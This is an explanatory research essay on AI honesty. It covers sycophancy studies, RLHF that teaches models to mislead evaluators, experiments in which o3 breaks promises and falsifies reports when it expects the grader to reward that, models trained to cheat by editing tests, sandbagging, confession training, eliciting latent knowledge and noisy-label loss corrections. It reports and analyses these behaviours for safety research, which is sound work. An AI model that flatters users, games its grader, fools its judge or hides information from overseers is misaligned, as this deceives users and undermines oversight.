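Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's belief even when it is false. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the researchers replied to its answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, even if the user sounded unsure.

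"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" includes a test that separates ignorance from sycophancy. The researchers chose 15 famous poems that every assistant attributed correctly when asked neutrally, then asked for an analysis of each poem while naming the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the false attribution, so at least some of these errors contradicted what the assistants believed.

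To test whether human judgements encouraged models to agree with users, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from data Anthropic had used to train reward models. They had GPT-4 describe each pair in terms of 23 features, then fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people preferred. Agreement with the user's views was one of the most predictive features. People also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal, so the two preferences conflicted when the user was wrong.

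They then wrote answers to 266 misconceptions and scored them with the reward model for Claude 2. A persuasive answer that agreed with the user scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they still scored lower 45% of the time. Similarly, in the table above, an explanation brings the true answer's score much closer to the top without making it the highest.

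Selecting answers for approval can still improve a sycophantic model's answers. The researchers told a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 answers to each misconception, and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. This reduced sycophancy overall, but on the hardest misconceptions about 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with 25% when a perfect judge of truth selected them.

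Shapira and colleagues work out when training makes sycophancy worse. If β is small, the model agrees more with a false belief when answers that endorse it have a higher average reward than answers that correct it. A majority of raters preferring agreement doesn't guarantee this, because the usual reward models turn preferences into log odds. Suppose raters prefer an endorsing answer to each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but to a tenth correction only 1% of the time. The average log odds are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60)/10, or about −0.09, so the corrections have the higher average reward. A very good correction can therefore offset many mediocre ones, if the model produces it often enough.

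To measure how often reward models favor endorsing a user's false belief over correcting it, the researchers generated 64 answers of each kind to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of questions. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest, as their theory predicts. They also derived the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which is a penalty for agreeing with false beliefs. To apply this penalty, a developer must know which of the users' beliefs are false, and that information is missing on questions the supervisor cannot judge.

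*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of openly available models from five families. Dropping an answer when the user objected was largely absent before post-training (the stages that follow pretraining) and present in every version after it. When the user named an alternative, most of the post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. Post-training includes ordinary fine-tuning as well as learning from preferences, so approval may not explain the whole effect.

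Agreeing with someone is only one way to win approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether models also learn to argue better for wrong answers. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using rewards meant to resemble human judgement. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points across three experiments, while correctness barely changed. When the output was wrong, evaluators became much more likely to accept it:

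| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, reward from general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures are less reliable than they look. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that they say made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original conclusion. They do not dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. But the size of the effect in ordinary training remains uncertain, and the figures in the table are not an estimate of it.

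### Testing whether a model follows its grader

A model that tries to please its grader behaves identically to one that tries to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

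One experiment compares two copies of the same model fine-tuned on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the automated grader prefers one kind of behaviour and the users or developers prefer the opposite. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The difference in behaviour between the two copies shows whose preference has more influence. The preferences must conflict because a model that learns only what the grader likes may reasonably infer that users like it too.

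The main experiment used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor never to use a certain file-editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish a programming task. One of two copies of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

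| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it thought the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence on style grew during training, while the balance between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little. Better learning from the documents in general would not easily explain that difference.

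They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tasks by editing the tests. A cheating version of the open model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The increase was much smaller for Kimi K2.5, from 2 to 15 points.

This is stronger evidence than a rise in sycophancy, because the researchers changed the verdict the model expected and its behaviour changed accordingly. But it comes from one training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The method also took a lot of adjustment to work reliably, so finding no effect in a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

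### Rewarding a separate confession

If the reward for an answer encourages the model to mislead, a developer could ask for a second report that doesn't affect that reward. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's work on this idea. After answering, the model writes a "confession" listing what a good answer should have done, whether its own answer did so, and any uncertainties. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty. A model that cheated keeps any reward it got by cheating and can get more by admitting it.

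The confession reward is still a form of approval. Barak and colleagues argue that telling the truth will usually be the easiest way to satisfy the judge, though they do not claim that the judge is impossible to fool. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of passing the tests by cheating, so cheating has the higher expected reward. Afterwards, it might have a 50% chance of convincing the judge that it did not cheat. It could instead confess and show the judge exactly how it cheated, which is the better choice if the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time.

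To test this, they trained a model against a weak judge on writing tasks that required a set number of words in each sentence. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write the required number after each sentence whether or not the sentence had that many words. The judge became worse at catching failures in the answers during training, but the confessions, which the same judge scored, became more accurate and eventually reached nearly 100% accuracy.

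In a later comparison on other kinds of misbehaviour, training made a model that had behaved badly much more likely to say that it had failed an objective, but made little difference when the model had behaved well. One exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability, where the confessions appeared to get worse. In most of the cases the researchers inspected, the model admitted to giving wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to avoid a consequence of scoring well.

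All of these admissions are fairly easy to check, and the incentive depends on that. In the code example, a model that invented a test result can confess that it never ran the test, and a judge with the record can confirm this. But the model might instead have said "it fails" only because it expected the hasty reader to agree. An honest confession would then say that the code probably works. If the judge makes the same mistake as the reader, it will accept that confession 20% of the time, but it will accept a claim that the answer was correct 80% of the time. The confession reward then favours the same false statement as the original reward.

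A judge that is merely inattentive can cause the same problem. Suppose it notices subtle tampering only once in 1,000 cases but misunderstands an honest explanation once in 20. A model that tampers then earns the reward 99.9% of the time if it stays silent and 95% of the time if it confesses. A bonus of a little over 5% of the ordinary reward for admitting serious misconduct would reverse the incentive. If the judge understood the explanation only 20% of the time, the bonus would have to be about four times the ordinary reward, which would also strengthen the incentive to invent confessions.

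The researchers reply that a model can rarely predict with certainty which false statements the judge will accept, so confessing is usually safer. They are exploring giving the judge more computing time than the model and heavily penalizing confessions that leave out tampering. These measures should help when the judge could find the problem with more effort or a hint about where to look. They help much less when the judge's mistake is predictable, because the model then has good reason to expect the judge to reject the truth.

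## Eliciting latent knowledge: answering honestly or predicting the labeller

Training only on questions that the supervisor gets right avoids rewarding predictable errors, but it doesn't determine how the model will answer questions that the supervisor can't judge. Those questions are often the reason for using a more capable model. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows in such cases. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, describes the problem using a story about a diamond.

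### The diamond and the camera

An AI runs a vault full of sensors and machinery that protect a diamond. It uses a predictor, a model that takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People watch the predicted footage and pick a plan that seems to keep the diamond safe. Many plans are too complicated for them to follow, and some end with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a camera that no longer shows the room, even though the footage looks fine. But the predictor could hardly predict a tampered camera's footage without representing the tampering somewhere in its internal state.

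The developer therefore trains a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads this internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The training answers come from people, who label only situations that they fully understand. For instance, a weak AI might run the vault, so that any tampering is obvious. Two very different reporters would fit these labels perfectly:

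- The direct translator finds the parts of the predictor's state that correspond to the diamond and reports what they imply.
- The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions, works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and reports that.

Suppose a thief puts up a screen showing a picture of the room and takes the diamond. The predictor's state implies a 0.01 probability that the diamond is still there, while a person watching the footage would say "yes" with probability 0.99. The direct translator reports the belief p, 0.01, and the human simulator reports the label forecast s, 0.99.

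The person need not be careless. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, a post from the same year, defines an ideal labeller's answer to a question q after an observation ω as

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(state | O(state) = ω)).

Here O(state) is what the person would see if the world were in that state. The person keeps the states that would have produced the footage, weighs them by their prior probability, and answers accordingly. The person reasons correctly but goes wrong if their model of the world leaves out the trick that fooled the camera.

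The idea goes back to posts that Paul Christiano wrote earlier in 2021. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* calls honest answering the "intended policy" and gaming the loss the "instrumental policy". *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* explains why training might favour the instrumental policy even if the labels contain no mistakes. A model that predicts events involving people already contains a model of people, so it needs little extra machinery to predict their answers. To answer honestly, it has to translate its own concepts into ordinary language. In Christiano's made-up example, the model of the world takes a trillion bits, and predicting human answers would add 1,000 bits to that, while translating would add 10,000. A learner that prefers the shortest description would therefore learn to predict human answers.

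Christiano proposed offsetting the bits needed for the translation by shortening the description of the rest of the model. The learner first specifies both ways of answering, which takes 11,000 bits. It then fills in the rest of its world model, including how people talk, on the condition that both ways of answering agree on the training questions. If only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible models of people satisfies that condition, imposing it saves 10,000 bits, and the total falls to 1,000 bits, the same as for predicting human answers alone. At best, this removes the disadvantage of honesty. Evan Hubinger, who worked on the proposal with Christiano, identified numerous problems with it in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*.

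### Correct labels and predictable mistakes

If every training label is correct, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in training and have the same loss. Which one the developer gets then depends on what else the training process favours, such as simple or fast networks. If some labels are predictably wrong, the loss itself favours the simulator, as any proper loss on a supervisor's labels would.

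Even a few mistakes matter. Suppose 2% of the labels are wrong in ways the model can foresee, and each reporter gives a probability of 0.99 to the answer it favours. The average log losses are:

- honest reporter: 0.98 × (−ln 0.99) + 0.02 × (−ln 0.01) ≈ 0.102 nats per label
- human simulator: −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.010 nats per label

The honest reporter can't reduce its loss much by being less confident. If it lowers every 0.99 to 0.98, the loss falls only to 0.098.

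Suppose the developer finds a training method that favours the honest reporter by 9,000 bits, reversing the gap in Christiano's example. For an ideal learner, about 68,000 labels, of which about 1,360 are wrong, would cancel this advantage. The more labels the developer collects, the lower the error rate must be to preserve the advantage. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a billion labels without a single such error.

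Christiano and colleagues regard this as the easier half of the problem, partly because the labels need not be perfect. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly* aims only for labels that are not wrong in any way the model can identify. If one chair hides another in a video, and neither the labeller nor the model notices, the wrong chair count does not favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues also suggest training a critic to point out how a labeller might be mistaken, and rechecking the few labels that most affect the reporter's behaviour.

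Another of their suggestions is to give an answer a loss of 1 if a person is confident that some alternative is clearly better, and 0 otherwise. In the earlier code example, a critic could explain that the odd-looking line might be harmless, and the hasty reader might then decline to judge. The model would no longer be penalised for answering that question honestly, but it would not be rewarded for it either, because every answer the reader declines to judge has a loss of 0.

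Better labels can also rule out the crudest simulators. A person could operate the vault, try to fool a second person who is watching, and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulates the watcher would get some of these labels wrong. But a reporter that simulates the best human reasoning, including checks for every known software flaw, would get them right. It would still miss an attack that exploits physics nobody understands. AI assistants could teach the labellers more physics, but the reporter could then simulate the better-informed labellers. Christiano and colleagues see no guarantee that human understanding, even with this help, would keep up with what the predictor learns.

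### Penalties on the reporter

A regularizer is an extra term in the loss that penalizes some property of the network other than its answers. Unlike a pointwise loss, it can distinguish two reporters that give identical answers in training. The hope is to find a property that human simulators have and direct translators lack.

Christiano and colleagues test such ideas on paper. One side proposes a way to train the reporter, and the other looks for a possible predictor and labeller for which that training would produce a simulator. They usually suppose that the predictor and labeller both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probability depends on certain others. The labeller's net has variables such as "the diamond is in the room", while the predictor's might describe individual atoms. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited the public to submit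 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 and gave out $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. It also published counterexamples to the main families of proposals, including the prizewinners.

A penalty on complexity might favour the translator when the predictor is small, but it can favour the simulator when the predictor is large. The simulator has to contain a person's whole way of reasoning, but its size depends only on the person. The translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's variables to the person's, which grows with the predictor. Christiano and colleagues give an example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules. The predictor tracks every cell, while people see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and think in terms of objects that move or decay. The translator must store the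 exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its size is proportional to the size of the patterns. The rules people use for the objects grow more slowly, so the simulator is simpler when the objects are large enough.

**Computation time.** A simulator must work through a person's reasoning to answer a question, whereas a translator can look up what the predictor has already computed. But looking things up may be slow if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, and the simulator's computation time stays fixed as long as the training questions need only easy inferences. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less discouraging because it depends on the training questions, and someone might devise questions on which simulating a person takes longer than translating.

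**Downstream variables.** The predictor works out the footage last. A simulator needs the footage, while a translator can read off the theft earlier, so the developer could penalize the reporter for all the computation behind whatever it reads. This fails when a careful thief first rigs the camera to keep showing a safe diamond and will steal the real one only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has worked out the rigging, it can already predict with certainty that a person will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. A reporter that answers "safe" at that point gets a smaller penalty than an honest one, which has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the theft happens.

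A consistency check can catch answers that look reasonable one at a time but form a strange pattern together. Suppose an innocuous-looking action has a 49% chance of tampering with the camera and a 1% chance of really protecting the diamond, so that the diamond looks safe about half the time. A person who thinks each has a 1% chance would consider them equally likely after seeing the diamond. Over many cases, a simulator therefore reports tampering 25% of the time and protection 25% of the time, but almost never both together. If the two reports were independent, they would coincide in about 6% of cases. A translator reports tampering 49% of the time and protection 1% of the time, which doesn't produce this pattern, so a developer could penalize the negative correlation.

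A dishonest reporter could start from the simulated answers and adjust them until the correlation disappears. To adjust them in the right direction, it needs information about where people's expectations are wrong. A model much smaller than the predictor might provide this, and using it could still take less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues say this argument is far from conclusive.

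**Usefulness for other tasks.** Many entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help another AI, for instance to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. Honest answers tell the other AI things that the footage does not show. But a reporter can also encode information in its choice of words or in arbitrary answers to questions on which people have no opinion. Restricting the wording and checking the answers for consistency makes this harder, but a reporter could still encode information in its answers to questions that no observation settles, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

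Other entrants reversed the idea and penalized a reporter if another model could easily adapt it to predict human behaviour. This should catch a plain simulator, but not one whose workings are scrambled so that no other model can use them. The scrambled version could still be simpler than a translator.

Three of the winning proposals involved training a series of reporters for gradually more capable predictors. Translation may be the simplest option for an early, simple predictor, and small updates might then preserve it. The Alignment Research Center relates this to a common view among machine learning researchers that a model that is honest early in training will stay honest, because becoming dishonest would take a larger change. Its counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second way of modelling the world, such as tracking moving shapes in the Game of Life as well as single cells.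 The translator then needs a new dictionary, and adding a simulator for the new part may be simpler.

### Do trained networks look like the counterexamples?

Most of these counterexamples assume that translation gets harder as the predictor grows, while simulating a person does not, but this may not be true of trained networks. Christiano and colleagues accept that large language models may think mostly in the same concepts as people. Translation would then be simple, and a mild preference for simplicity might be enough to favour honest answers. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* reports that many of the optimists among the machine learning researchers Christiano had talked to expected sufficiently capable models to generalize by reporting their beliefs.

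Christiano and colleagues reply that a counterexample only needs to be possible. They want a method that works however the network turns out, because one that works on human-level models might fail soon afterwards with little warning. They also expect a real, messy network to do some reasoning that resembles a Bayes net, along with much else, so they doubt that a method that fails in the simple case would work in the messy one.

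This is a good reason to keep looking for a method with a guarantee, but it doesn't establish how often an ordinary method would fail, and the counterexamples don't show which reporter a given training run will produce. Given this uncertainty, the researchers suggest training many reporters with different data and regularizers, and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. One honest reporter would then be enough, even if nobody knew in advance which method would produce it.

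### Probes on deliberately unreliable models

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early experimental test on models they had taught to give wrong answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, they fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake when the name was "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, the mistake was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high.

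The researchers then trained probes, simple linear classifiers that read a model's internal activations. In the main test, they trained each probe to predict Alice's answers on only her easiest questions, then applied it to Bob's hardest ones. A probe could fit the training data equally well by finding a representation of the truth or of what the model was about to output, much as the direct translator and the human simulator both fit theirs. The two representations give different results under Bob's name, where the model's output is often false.

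The probes mostly followed the truth, especially when they read the middle layers of the network. Mallen and colleagues measured this by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen true statement than to a randomly chosen false one. A probe that learned Bob's answers scored 0.53 on average on Bob's hard questions, close to guessing, and one that learned the truth from Alice's scored 0.87 on hers. The best method closed 75% of this gap, which corresponds to a score of about 0.79. When the probes did not also have to generalize from easy to hard questions, the figure was 89%. The results varied a great deal by subject, from 40% on science questions to 92% on sentiment. (Two of the datasets had such small gaps that their percentages mean little.)

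A second method learned what a model's activations normally look like on Alice's easy questions and flagged anything unusual, rather than recovering the right answer. It needed no examples of untruthful answers and distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95.

These results show that fine-tuning a model to give false answers can leave a readable representation of the truth inside it. But the models had at most 12 billion parameters, and the fine-tuning had also taught them the correct answers under Alice's name. The rival explanation, that the probe detected Bob's answers, was also easier to rule out than a human simulator. Such a probe would have done badly in training because Alice's labels contain none of Bob's mistakes, whereas a human simulator fits all of its training data. A harder test would include a representation of what the labeller will believe that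 matches the truth on every training question but differs from it later.

### Telling the model how good the evaluator is

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026), Harris, Corra and colleagues leave the flawed feedback as it is, but add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. When they use the model, they describe a better evaluator than any that appeared in training.

This makes the label forecast depend on the description. In the code example, the model might forecast a "true" label with probability 0.2 if the prompt describes a hasty reader and 0.7 if it describes a careful one. For a reader who is never wrong, the label is the truth, so the forecast would be 0.9, the same as the model's belief. A model that takes the description literally can therefore report its belief by forecasting the label, which is what a proper loss rewards. However, no training label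 comes from such a reader, so the loss doesn't test whether the model has learned to do this.

In its prize results, the Alignment Research Center considered a similar proposal to train on a series of increasingly careful evaluators, numbered in order, and extrapolate. The center objected that the model would probably learn how the training data for each number was produced. Given a number that no real evaluator had, the model might behave badly or infer the most likely explanation for the number, which could be a mistake in the data. Harris and colleagues discuss the same worry. They argue that a model will treat even a hypothetical description as informative to some extent, because descriptions were informative in training, but they say they are uncertain.

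Their first experiment tested political balance. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on texts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, with prompts that named the viewpoint. At test time, the prompt described an unbiased evaluator, which had never appeared in training. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 64.8% of the resulting pairs of answers even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without viewpoint descriptions and 49.4% for one trained with shuffled descriptions. The original model scored 82.0%, although it also refused more often. The descriptions therefore undid some of the damage from one-sided training data, but did not make the model more balanced than it was before fine-tuning. Even-handedness is also a matter of style and fairness, so this experiment is weak evidence about whether a model reports its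 beliefs.

The second experiment is closer to the question. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. Reinforcement learning rewarded it as follows, where g is the evaluator's "suggestibility":

| User's answer | Reward for saying "correct" | Reward for saying "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 or g, whichever is larger | 0 |
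| Wrong | g | 1 |

In training, g varied evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt stated it as a percentage from 33% to 100%. At test time the prompt stated 0%. The averages over nine training runs with different random seeds were:

| Model | Wrongly accepted the user's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without descriptions | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
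| Trained with correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The figures for wrong acceptances are apparently shares of all problems, and only about half the problems came with a wrong answer, so the untrained model was accepting nearly every wrong answer. Correct descriptions more than halved the rate, but only six of the nine runs learned to respond strongly to the description. The other three stayed sycophantic.

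The reward formula makes the improvement less surprising. Whenever g is below 1, the honest answer gets the highest reward, whether the user is right or wrong. g was below 1 in about half the training prompts, so training had already rewarded honest answers to stricter evaluators. The test moved the percentage outside the training range, but the best answer stayed the same. The formula also helps explain why training without descriptions changed so little. The average value of g was 1, so a model that was not given g would get the same average reward for accepting a wrong answer as for rejecting it.

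A stricter test would keep g above 1 throughout training. Accepting a wrong answer would then always earn more than rejecting it, and any honesty at 0% would have to come from the model's understanding of the description.

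## Correcting the loss for known supervisor errors

A developer who knows how often a supervisor errs can account for those errors in the loss instead of the prompt. As before, e₁ is the chance that the supervisor labels a true statement false, and e₀ is the chance that it labels a false statement true. The developer can use these two rates to rewrite a proper loss so that it rewards the model for reporting its own belief, even though every label still comes from the supervisor.

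### Deriving the corrected loss

Let L(q, 1) and L(q, 0) be the losses that a report q would get if the developer could score it against the truth. The developer sees only labels, so they need a replacement loss M that takes a label but has the right average. A true statement gets the label "true" with probability 1 − e₁, and a false one gets it with probability e₀. M must therefore satisfy

(1 − e₁) · M(q, 1) + e₁ · M(q, 0) = L(q, 1)

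e₀ · M(q, 1) + (1 − e₀) · M(q, 0) = L(q, 0).

These are two linear equations with two unknowns, and the solution is

M(q, 1) = [(1 − e₀) · L(q, 1) − e₁ · L(q, 0)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

M(q, 0) = [(1 − e₁) · L(q, 0) − e₀ · L(q, 1)] / (1 − e₀ − e₁).

*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) presents this correction as a way to train classifiers. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) applies it to proper scoring rules, to score forecasters on questions whose answers nobody knows yet. In both cases, the average corrected loss of any report equals its ordinary loss against the truth, so the same report minimizes both.

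Suppose the model's belief is 0.9, e₁ is 0.3 and e₀ is 0.1. The label forecast is then 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64, and the ordinary Brier score rewards a report of 0.64. The corrected Brier score treats a report of 0.9 as follows:

| Supervisor's label | How often | Ordinary loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 64% | 0.01 | −0.39 |
| False | 36% | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.09 |

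For any report q, the expected corrected loss is 0.09 + (q − 0.9)², which is lowest when q = 0.9. A report of 0.64 now has an expected loss of 0.16.

One entry in the table is negative, and *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) notes that this can happen even when the original loss is always positive. This is harmless for the Brier score, which is bounded, but log loss is unbounded. With the same error rates, the corrected log loss on a statement labelled "true" is −1.5 ln q + 0.5 ln(1 − q), which falls without limit as q approaches 1. A network that can memorize its training labels could therefore keep lowering its loss by reporting near-certainty in each of them. Natarajan and colleagues' result assumes a bounded loss, which excludes log loss.

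The developer can also use the error rates to convert the report q into the label forecast it implies, e₀ + (1 − e₀ − e₁)q, and score that forecast with unmodified log loss. A belief of 0.9 becomes a label forecast of 0.64, so reporting the belief is again best, and the loss cannot fall below zero. But Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, point out that a network able to memorize every label would still do best by reporting certainty in each label, if labels are right more often than wrong. Both corrections depend on the model learning a rule that covers many questions.

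A developer who only needs true-or-false answers can simply move the cutoff applied to the label forecast. The belief is above one half exactly when the label forecast is above (1 + e₀ − e₁)/2, so in the example the cutoff moves from 0.5 to 0.4. Natarajan and colleagues build this correction into training by weighting the labels, which in the example means a weight of 0.6 for "true" labels and 0.4 for "false" labels. On one artificial dataset, their methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted.

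### Error rates that vary from question to question

Now take the code with the odd-looking line. Suppose that for code of this kind e₁ is really 0.8, while e₀ is still 0.1. The model still believes 0.9, but its label forecast falls to 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19. The developer knows nothing about the odd line and goes on using 0.3 and 0.1. For any assumed rates, the report that the corrected loss rewards is

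(s − e₀) / (1 − e₀ − e₁),

which here is 0.09/0.6 = 0.15. The uncorrected loss would have rewarded 0.19, so the correction has made matters slightly worse. With these rates it pushes every label forecast away from 0.25, and a forecast that starts on the wrong side ends up further from the belief.

The corrected loss can reward reports that differ from the model's beliefs even when the developer assumes the right average error rate. Suppose that one true statement in ten is about code with the odd line, and that the supervisor rejects 80% of those statements and about 24% of the rest. It then rejects 30% of true statements overall, as the developer assumed. If the model's belief is 0.9 throughout, the corrected loss rewards it for reporting 0.15 on code with the odd line and 0.98 on other code.

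The corrected loss is still a pointwise loss, so the report that minimizes it depends on the question only through s. That report can recover the belief only if s determines p, which requires the error rates to be the same for every question. More precisely, as Liu and colleagues state it, the label must be independent of the model's information once the truth is fixed. Natarajan and colleagues make much the same assumption, as do Zhang and Sabuncu. A supervisor who rejects 30% of working code at random satisfies this condition, but the hasty reader does not, because a model that sees the odd line can infer that a "false" label is likely even if the code works.

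In principle, the error rates could be different for each question. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) gives a corrected loss of this kind, which reduces to Natarajan and colleagues' version when the rates are constant. If the developer entered 0.8 for code with the odd line, the loss would reward 0.9 there too. But as *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) explains, this kind of correction uses knowledge of the noise rates at each input, and the labels alone do not supply it. A label forecast of 0.19 is what one would see if:

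- the belief is 0.9, e₁ is 0.8 and e₀ is 0.1;
- the belief is 0.15, e₁ is 0.3 and e₀ is 0.1; or
- the belief is 0.19 and the supervisor never errs.

More labels would pin down the 0.19 more exactly without favouring any of the three.

Burns and colleagues have some evidence of how much this matters in language models. They took correct labels and flipped enough of them to match a weak model's error rate, choosing the labels at random, by longest or shortest prompt, or by a strong model's confidence. The student learned errors on the longest prompts much faster than it learned a weak model's errors, while with random errors its accuracy often kept improving throughout training. Accuracy varied widely across the students, even though a developer who knew only the overall error rate would have applied the same correction in every case.

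### Estimating the error rates

The most direct method is to check the supervisor against statements the developer already knows to be true or false. If the supervisor rejects 80% of working code with the odd line, the developer needs about 400 working examples to estimate that rate with a standard error of 0.02. The developer also has to know that this kind of code needs a separate estimate.

Knowing what fraction of statements are true is not enough by itself to determine the supervisor's error rates. If 80% are true and the supervisor labels 58% true, the supervisor could be mislabeling 30% of the true statements and 10% of the false ones, or 27.5% of the true statements and none of the false ones.

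With several supervisors, the developer can use how often they agree. Liu and colleagues assume three labellers whose errors are independent once the truth is fixed and whose average error rates are the same on every question. Let α be how often one labeller says "true", β how often two both do, and γ how often all three do. If a share w of the statements is true, then

α = w(1 − e₁) + (1 − w)e₀

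β = w(1 − e₁)² + (1 − w)e₀²

γ = w(1 − e₁)³ + (1 − w)e₀³.

With w = 0.8 and the usual error rates, these come to 0.58, 0.394 and 0.2746. Two solutions fit those three numbers, the correct one and one in which only 20% of the statements are true and the labellers reject 90% of the true ones and accept 70% of the false ones. A developer who knows whether most statements are true can tell which solution is correct. Liu and colleagues prove that agreement among four or more labellers adds nothing further. Liu and Chen had earlier given a direct formula for the error rates when the developer knows w exactly.

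The method's weak point is its assumption of independence. If three labellers make identical mistakes, all three frequencies are 0.58, and the equations imply that 58% of the statements are true and that the labellers never err. Because the method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, shared mistakes make the labellers look more accurate than they are. Liu and colleagues say that no mechanism can elicit honest predictions without access to the truth if the labellers have side information that lets them coordinate their reports.

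A developer who suspected the odd-looking line could apply the method separately to code containing it. Hasty readers might well err independently on this code, each rejecting working code 80% of the time. But the developer would have to know whether most of the code works, and a developer who reads as hastily as the supervisor would get this wrong. If 80% of it works and the developer thinks most of it is broken, the equations return e₁ = 0.9 and e₀ = 0.2. The corrected loss then rewards a report of (0.19 − 0.2)/(−0.1) = 0.1, when the model's belief is 0.9.

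Liu and colleagues tested their scores on 14 datasets of human forecasts, where the assumptions probably hold only roughly. Under each of three scoring rules, the surrogate scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the true scores on nine datasets, though they tended to be about 20% too low. Of the forecasters whom the surrogate Brier score placed in the top tenth, 40% belonged there. When the researchers kept only four or five forecasts per question, the correlations fell. These results are encouraging for ranking people, but they do not test whether a model trained on such scores would report its beliefs on questions that mislead most of the labellers. (Scoring people against one another's answers in this way belongs to a wider family of methods called peer prediction.)

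### Why the correction becomes unstable

The correction divides by 1 − e₀ − e₁, so it magnifies chance variation in the labels. Liu and colleagues give the variance of the corrected loss for a fixed report:

s(1 − s) · [L(q, 1) − L(q, 0)]² / (1 − e₀ − e₁)².

For a report of 0.9 under the Brier score, with a belief of 0.9, this gives:

| Labels | e₁ | e₀ | Variance | Labels needed for the same precision |
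|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 0 | 0 | 0.058 | 1 |
| Typical code | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.41 | 7 |
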